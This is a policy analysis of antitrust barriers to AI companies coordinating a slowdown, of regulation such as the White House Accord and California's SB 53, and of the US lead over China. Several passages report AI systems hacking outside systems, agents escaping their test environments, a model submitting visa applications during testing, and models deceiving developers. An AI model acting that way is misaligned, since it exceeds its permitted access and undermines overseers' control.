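The closest American precedent on an agreement to slow research is a lawsuit over pollution controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired to hold back the development and installation of devices to clean car exhaust. According to the complaint, they had agreed to share patents, to install new devices only on dates that suited all of them, and not to compete in publicizing their progress. In 1964 they told California that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before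 the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models.

The companies settled that October without admitting wrongdoing. Under the consent decree, which a court approved and could enforce, they promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls, not to exchange confidential research on those controls, and to license the shared patents free to anyone who asked.

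The carmakers were accused of delaying a safety technology. AI developers would be delaying a technology they consider dangerous so that they could make it safer, which is morally almost the opposite. But the Justice Department's legal theory, that companies must compete in research as well as in price, applies to both. The case never went to trial, so it doesn't bind later courts and is best read as evidence of what prosecutors consider illegal.

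The carmakers' case also shows why antitrust authorities distrust this kind of cooperation. The carmakers had presented their patent-sharing pact as a public service that would speed up the fight against smog. Suppliers outside the pact built the pollution-control devices themselves, and without them outsiders would not have known that the industry could move faster. If every leading AI developer joined a pause, there might be no outside developer to show that a claimed safety problem was already solved.

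### Parallel decisions and joint lobbying

Companies may legally slow down at the same time if each decides independently. In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court said it is "not in itself unlawful" for a few large companies to each hold back because they expect the others to respond. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Court dismissed the case because the customers had described parallel behavior and merely asserted that the companies had agreed to it.

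An AI developer may therefore postpone its next model after seeing that its rivals have postponed theirs. Developers can get some way toward a slowdown like this, but only by responding to what they can see, such as a delayed release. They can't see a training run inside another company's data center, and arranging to be shown it would start to look like an agreement.

AI companies may also jointly ask Congress for a mandatory slowdown. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, the Sherman Act doesn't apply to competitors who lobby the government together, even if what they want would hurt their rivals. In *Noerr*, the Court protected a deceptive publicity campaign that railroads had run for laws that would burden trucking companies. The doctrine doesn't protect a private agreement to start the slowdown while the companies wait for Congress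 to answer. It also doesn't protect every effort to influence rules. In 1988 the Court refused to protect makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring who had packed a private standards group's meeting to keep plastic pipe out of its code.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in northern California. They are suing on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

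The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down, that progress will now be "slower than competition would otherwise produce," and that subscriptions will be worth less as a result. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs believe the coordination began to take shape months earlier.

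The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies determine safety. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, and the law protects those requests.

The Supreme Court's 1939 decision in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* helps those alleging a conspiracy. A cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. There was no evidence that the distributors had discussed it, but the Court still found a conspiracy because each took part knowing that the plan depended on the others. Amodei's essay was also an open invitation to named competitors, and they answered within hours.

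But the distributors then did what the letter asked, whereas the AI chief executives endorsed a slower pace only in general terms, which isn't the same as agreeing to a plan. The pause OpenAI began on September 20 had an obvious cause of its own, since one of its models had just reached the internet. The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss, which is hard when nobody can say what models the companies would otherwise have released.

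When the plaintiffs filed the suit, no court had yet approved the class, and the companies didn't immediately comment. A suit like this usually faces a motion to dismiss first, and *Twombly* gives the companies a good argument for dismissal. If the case survived, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. They would look for statements like Altman's remark to his staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. The suit may be weak, but company lawyers can see from it that a few friendly posts about slowing down are enough to get a company sued. The companies can also cite it as a respectable reason to avoid promises specific enough to have any effect.

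### The argument over an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them. The government wouldn't have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, but that the companies could start giving each other confidence without waiting for an exemption or a law.

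The two may disagree less than they seem to. Companies can compare tests and describe accidents with little antitrust risk today, and that may be all Altman meant. But his answer looks too relaxed for a binding limit on how fast anyone trains new models. A waiver limited to conversations wouldn't cover such a limit, because it would let developers discuss a slowdown but not agree to one.

Officials in Washington were hostile to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on September 15 that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let existing companies stop competing with each other. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name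 Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar charge from the administration, a moat being whatever protects a company from competitors. It describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations.

Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate outside antitrust law. Earlier in the year, other senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

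Critics outside government reached similar conclusions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they accept that safety talks should happen and propose a way to structure them. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether rivals who slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that shut out competitors. Another thought developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred direct regulation. At least one respondent thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

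The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so this isn't a survey of the profession. The guidance the experts prefer can reassure companies about joint testing, but it can't make an agreement to stop training legal if the statute forbids it. One respondent thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent the agencies from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for added safety.

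Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. The developers asking for permission to coordinate would profit most from less competition, and a pause that also kept newcomers out would protect their position. But his objection is to trusting the companies with a waiver, so it would be weaker against a slowdown that the government designed and supervised, with rules that newcomers could meet.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

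Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of a specific proposal in advance. The department may say that it doesn't currently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to take a position. Felstead suspects that AI developers haven't used the procedure partly because they fear the department would decline, leaving them having described their plans to the prosecutor and learned nothing. Even a favorable letter doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. The review needn't be slow. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about the emergency within seven days.

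General guidelines would help more companies at once. From 2000 to 2024, the two agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with safety zones for arrangements they presumed lawful. One zone covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. A pause by all the leading American developers would exceed the market-share limit, and it could meet the research test only if the agencies counted Chinese developers as close substitutes. Almost any pause that included enough developers to work would fall outside safety zones like these.

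The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were outdated. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his later suspicion of an exemption doesn't mean he opposes guidance. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and commenters asked them in several submissions to protect safety cooperation between AI developers. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but courts could still disagree.

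The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives firmer protection by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures. Participants who notify the government in advance are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Developers could probably use the act to design and run tests together. But its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a product, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

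The same act covers organizations that set technical standards through an open and balanced process. That could help a common auditor if it also qualified as a standards body. However, the protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part in the organization, so developers who paused on the auditor's advice wouldn't be covered.

A 2015 law that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats without antitrust liability is the precedent for letting AI developers exchange warnings. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. Under such a law, a developer could safely tell its rivals that a model had failed a hacking test. It is much more doubtful that they could then safely agree to stop work, because the draft protects exchanges of information and assistance but doesn't mention limits on development.

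Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about mobilizing industry, is the existing power that comes closest to fitting a pause. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims over actions they take under those agreements. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, but Section 708 is permanent. The government used it to coordinate makers of medical supplies in 2020 and nuclear fuel companies in 2025.

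The law's conditions would address some of the critics' objections. The president must find a possible direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness for it, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Officials chair the meetings, and the government publishes the agreement. Using a law meant to increase production to slow AI down would be unusual, and someone would probably challenge it in court. A bigger difficulty is that the president must be willing to use the law, and in September Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy."

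Congress could remove the antitrust risk by requiring every frontier developer to slow down under the same conditions. States can also shield companies, if the state clearly adopts a policy that displaces competition and actively supervises how companies carry it out. This protection dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California program that limited the supply of raisins. A state wouldn't protect developers if it only approved of a slowdown and let them set their own limits.

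### Europe, and agreements between governments

An American exemption wouldn't protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, the first time it had treated collusion over technical development alone as a cartel. An agreement is exempt if it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and doesn't eliminate competition. Joint safety research could meet those conditions more easily than a joint halt. An auditor would also have to be careful, because the Commission has fined a Swiss consultancy, AC-Treuhand, for helping to run cartels among chemical companies.

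None of these laws stops the United States and China from agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to businesses, not to governments that sign treaties. If Congress required American developers to comply with such a treaty, they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. A private agreement between American and Chinese companies has no such protection, because the Sherman Act also covers trade with foreign nations. If Anthropic and Moonshot agreed to delay their next models, American customers could sue them both.

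A foreign government's orders can also protect companies from American antitrust claims. American buyers of vitamin C won a judgment of nearly $150 million against Chinese manufacturers that had coordinated their prices and exports, but a federal appeals court threw it out in 2021 because Chinese law had required the coordination. Chinese developers who slowed down on Beijing's orders would have a similar defense. American developers already know one another well enough to agree on a slowdown, but they would have more trouble making it legal because they have no comparable defense until Congress, a state or the president acts.

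## Government rules as a way to bind American developers

A law requiring every American developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that never wanted to slow down. The government would also punish cheating, so enforcement wouldn't depend on rivals noticing and retaliating.

The expected penalty for breaking a limit has to exceed the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that races while its rival slows gets 5 instead of 3, so it will slow down only if the expected penalty is more than 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty itself has to be more than 4. Similarly, a company that could gain $1 billion by jumping ahead and has an even chance of being caught must face a fine of more than $2 billion. The government can also take away what the violator gained. The FTC has made companies delete models that they trained on improperly collected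 data, and a pacing law could likewise require developers to delete models trained in breach of a limit.

### Why one holdout matters

Suppose four of the five American frontier developers agree to advance at half speed, while Meta starts four months behind them and continues at full speed. Meta gains half a month on them every month and catches up after eight months. The other four then have to either let Meta take the lead or abandon the slowdown. Because they can foresee this, they may never start slowing down.

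Meta is a plausible holdout. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, wasn't among the chief executives who backed Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. Meta also took in about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising, so it can pay for an AI race with advertising income.

Nvidia publishes its own models, but its power to undermine a slowdown comes from selling chips to other developers. An agreement among developers couldn't stop it from supplying a newcomer who hadn't joined. A law could require chip sellers to report large orders, or to refuse orders from a developer in breach, which would force Nvidia to help enforce the limit.

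Open-weight releases are harder to regulate because nobody can recall a published model. A fine punishes the developer but leaves the copies in use, so a rule has to apply before release. Open weights also weaken a waiting period. If Meta published a strong model, as it used to do with its Llama series, every other laboratory could use it for research the same day, unless the law also covered research with other developers' models. Congress could extend the law to cover such research at American laboratories, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing its next model in China.

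### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. All five American frontier developers took part, along with their main chip supplier.

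The companies committed themselves to four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost clause by clause:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into systems.
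- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

This closely resembles financial auditing, except that the auditor of a listed American company applies accounting standards the company didn't write and answers to a public board that Congress created after the Enron scandal. Under the Accord, each company designs its own controls and hires its own auditor, who checks whether those controls are "operating as intended," so weak controls would pass if they operated as intended.

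A company could satisfy all four layers of the Accord and still train models as fast as its chips allow, which is presumably why Huang could sign it in the same month that he called for going as fast as possible. OpenAI was in its second pause that day, but the Accord hadn't required the pause and didn't affect when it would end.

The text also set no dates. The companies later agreed on some deadlines with the administration, which published them on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors still have no deadline for completing any work.

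The Accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding," and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The government can still apply pressure. In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An Anthropic model prompted its first action by submitting visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that want federal contracts will take the warning seriously,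 but it is hard to plan around because it doesn't state a consequence.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, defended the Accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump made a more practical argument, that models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect. This defense has some merit, since the companies understand their models better than any agency does, and a voluntary text took weeks to produce while a statute might take years. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

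Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself could reduce the harm. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him and reports that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Pascal's view gained support the same day, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal safety team can restrain a company only as far as its executives allow.

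Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the Accord a start. Its signers, including Trump, agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei had been asking for binding rules since June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* described legislators as slow to act. It called for mandatory testing for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and for government power to block dangerous systems (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November essay outlines a law built on five principles, some of which would slow developers more than others.

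| Principle | What it would involve | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess the dangers of their models | None directly |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test models | Slows a developer whose model fails, if the government can then block further work |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors work inside each company | None directly, but they can see whether the company is keeping to a limit |
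| Speed limits against full recursive self-improvement | A waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Delays each generation |
| Pacing the frontier | Government and industry control how fast the best models improve | Limits speed by design |

Rules on risk assessment, audits and evaluators are the easiest for a legislature to pass, because they put little burden on the companies and the signers of the Accord have already accepted weaker versions of most of them. If Congress enacted only these rules, it would make safety practices law but leave the pace of development almost unchanged. The rules would still be of some use to people who want a slowdown, because evaluators with legal backing could give each company the assurance it needs in a stag hunt that its rivals are cooperating too. But Congress would have to pass limits on pace later, possibly with less time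 and less public attention.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for example by supporting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. When Sacks made the same charge in October 2025, Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with revenue under $500 million. He also said that hurting startups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

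The charge of regulatory capture applies to some parts of the plan more than others. A waiting period only for models well beyond today's would restrict the companies at the frontier, Anthropic as much as any, and wouldn't affect startups building weaker models. Licensed testing is more open to abuse, since large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't, and former employees of the laboratories would be obvious candidates to run the testing firms. A slowdown that froze companies' relative positions would also benefit whoever was ahead. These are reasons to set the thresholds high and to keep companies from choosing their own testers. They are a weak argument against having a law, because without one the companies would control their own regulation anyway.

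### California's law and the fight to override it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the closest thing to a binding American rule. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York has passed a similar law.

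California has in effect made the companies' own promises enforceable. But the law doesn't tell a developer what to promise, and a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons. Companies therefore have a motive to promise only what they are sure to deliver. The incident rules also have gaps. In the version the legislature passed, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack would have to fall into another category, such as the one for models that deceive their developers. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the billions at stake in a race. Much depends on how officials apply the law, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

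Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation. That December Trump signed an executive order to counter the variation in state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as causing a costly compliance regime. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court but can't repeal it. The administration has therefore also proposed a federal framework that would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

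Advocates of pacing have their own reasons to want a national rule. A developer could avoid a California limit on the pace of development by training its models in Texas, and fifty different waiting periods would be impractical. But a federal law that replaced state rules with little of its own would leave developers less constrained than they are now. Congress could avoid this by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, though this is the option the industry least wants.

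OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess the models. The proposal supports Sacks's suspicion of the companies better than Amodei's waiting period does. If a bill preempts state law immediately but leaves the thresholds to an agency that doesn't exist yet, developers could go years without a binding rule.

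### Federal and European powers

Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, under which developers can give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The arrangement is voluntary, allows 30 days for review, and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre welcomed it as an important step but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). The details were also secret, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the review framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government could learn from a confidential review how capable a new model is, but rival developers get no assurance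 about one another.

The FTC has a more coercive power, since it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. By mid-October it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A company that tells customers it has hired an independent auditor when it hasn't could be deceiving them, so the Accord may have a little legal force as well as moral force. But deception law only covers what a company has said, and none of the signers has promised to develop AI at a particular pace.

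The European Union can impose the largest fines. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company of Meta's size, 3% is about $6 billion, enough to deter the $1 billion cheat described earlier.

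The Commission can use these powers to enforce safety duties, but the EU's AI Act doesn't limit how fast anyone improves a model. It is also unclear whether the Act applies inside a laboratory. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped their test environments, but some lawyers think the Act exempts such testing as research. Even if it does apply, the Commission's strongest threat is to close the European market. A developer could accept that for a while and keep using its newest model at home to build the next one.

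### Asking a court to stop development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Four of the five defendants were already facing the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down, so they now have to deny that agreement in one court while arguing in another that they shouldn't be forced to slow down.

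If the nonprofits won, every American frontier developer would have to pause, including any that wanted to continue, and the pause would not carry the antitrust risk. The nonprofits' evidence includes Anthropic's share prospectus, which, as Basu notes, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

They will probably still lose. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition statute have to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, and a future catastrophe hasn't caused any such loss. An organization can sometimes count the staff time it has spent responding to a practice as a loss, which may give these plaintiffs standing. But judges can refuse to apply the statute where they would have to make complicated economic policy, and deciding when AI research may resume would clearly require that.

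Suits over harm that has already happened have better prospects. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-crime law, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. Such damages make carelessness more expensive, but they do much less to slow development, because a developer that races without an accident owes nothing.

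### The Congress that sits from January 2027

In September a federal law looked unlikely. Trump opposed one, Congress was deadlocked, and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that events had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. In November the Democrats won both houses by wide margins. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well while the industry's had done poorly. The article also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races, so few members owe their seats to the issue.

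Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would probably have to help, and some might. In 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley, who opposes an antitrust exemption for the companies, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing program before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would regulate only release, so a developer could still use an untested model for its own research.

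Trump's signature is the bigger obstacle, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The most likely bargain would give him the preemption he wants in exchange for binding federal duties. Those duties could plausibly include audits and incident reports, especially as he has already signed a document that raises the possibility of making audits law. A speed limit seems much less likely, because he praises the companies for policing themselves and his adviser considers Amodei's plan a racket. Another serious accident could change that, as the Hugging Face attack changed the companies' position.

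The new majorities can investigate AI companies without Trump's approval. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A committee could use a subpoena to find out how capable a company's unreleased models are and how much of the company's research those models do. The findings would help Congress write a limit, but wouldn't allow it to impose one. If Trump vetoes every version, the next chance comes with a new president in January 2029. The AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing to have begun by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which may already have happened by then.

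## How long American developers could slow without China

If Congress ordered every American developer to slow down, Chinese developers could carry on as before. The most common objection to a US-only slowdown is that Chinese developers would take the lead. How soon that would happen depends on how far ahead American developers are, how much they slow down, and how fast Chinese developers advance.

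### How big the lead is

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models soon after release. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, suggested a smaller gap. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, had released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. At hacking, it matched a Claude model released four months earlier, in February.

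CAISI gives each model hundreds of tasks and analyzes the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate how hard each task is and how capable each model is, and puts the models on one scale. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score.

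On a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A newer Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this comparison leaves out Chinese models with private weights, so it isn't quite an estimate of the national lead.

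A follower's lag in months can also shrink when the frontier speeds up, even if the gap in ability stays the same. The average gap in the newer comparison was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024. If open-weight models were only four months behind, the frontier had likely been rising faster than usual.

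The gap looks much smaller as a percentage than as a lag in months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scored 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released the same month, scored 145, a difference of about 5%, or a little over six months of progress at the usual rate.

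The choice of tests matters too. On the high school math problems in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored above 95%, so those tests can't separate them. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't train for a test they have never seen, and they choose which results to advertise. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

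Kimi K3 also beat both of those models in users' votes on front-end coding, which prompted Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the British and American testing institutes found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In November, the analyst Dan Wang still put the American lead at six to nine months (*America and China*, Freedom Frequency).

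Six months is a reasonable working figure, and anything from four to eight months is defensible. But all these estimates compare released models, and nobody outside the companies knows how the unreleased ones compare.

### How quickly China would catch up

Let L be the American lead in months. Suppose that American progress slows to a fraction r of its old rate, and that Chinese progress runs at a fraction c of that same old rate. Each month the gap shrinks by c − r, so it closes after

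L/(c − r) months.

If c is no larger than r, the gap never closes.

With the eight-month lead that CAISI found in April, China catches up after 16 months if American developers go at half speed (r = 0.5) and Chinese developers keep up the full old pace (c = 1). If Chinese developers manage only 80% of that pace (c = 0.8), it takes about 27 months. With the six-month lead, the same two cases give 12 and 20 months. In a full pause (r = 0), a six-month lead lasts six months at c = 1.

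| American lead | Half speed, c = 1 | Half speed, c = 0.8 | Half speed, c = 0.5 | Full pause, c = 1 | Full pause, c = 0.8 | Full pause, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 13 | never | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 months | 12 | 20 | never | 6 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 8 months | 16 | 27 | never | 8 | 10 | 16 |

These are the months until the lead is gone, not the extra time gained for safety work. After t months at rate r, American AI is (1 − r)t months behind where it would otherwise have been. If China keeps up the full pace (c = 1), this delay is exactly L when the gap closes, whatever r is. For example, a year at half speed and a six-month pause both delay American AI by six months and use up a six-month lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than the United States can get by itself if c = 1.

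If c, China's speed as a fraction of normal American speed, is below 1, a gentle slowdown delays American AI more than a sharp one does. With a six-month lead and c = 0.8, a pause delays American AI by 7.5 months before China catches up, while slowing to half speed delays it by 10 months. At 60% speed, the lead lasts 30 months and the delay is 12 months.

The proposals closest to becoming law are much milder than a long pause. Lifland estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay American AI by about three and a half to five months in total. If Chinese developers never slowed, a six-month American lead would shrink to between one and two and a half months. The objection that slowing down hands China the lead is therefore fairly weak against the waiting period Amodei proposed, though it is strong against a long unilateral pause.

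The formula assumes steady rates of progress, which recursive self-improvement would disrupt. Suppose American developers stop short of letting AI run their research, but a Chinese developer does so and triples its speed. With c = 3 and American progress at half speed, a six-month lead lasts less than two and a half months. This is the best reason not to plan on using the whole lead. Keeping two months in reserve means replacing L with L − 2, which cuts the year at half speed to eight months. Even that plan requires measuring the lead to within a month or two, which is difficult because the measured lag drops suddenly each time a Chinese developer releases a major model and rises gradually between releases.

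The lead also differs from company to company. On the Artificial Analysis index in October, Anthropic's best model was 12 points ahead of Moonshot's, and Google's was 4 points ahead. If 12 points equal a six-month lead, Google's 4 points equal about two months, and if Google slowed to half speed, Moonshot would pass it after four months. Google would therefore have a reason to leave a domestic slowdown long before the United States as a whole lost its lead.

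### What sets the speed of Chinese developers

Over the past few years c has been close to 1, since the gap has neither closed nor widened for long. Lately c may have been a little higher. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were six to ten months behind the frontier at the start of 2025, and four to seven months behind in a later analysis. If the gap took a year to a year and a half to shrink that much, open models were improving roughly 15 to 20% faster than the frontier.

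They did this with far less computing power. Wang puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If compute were all that mattered, the gap would have widened.

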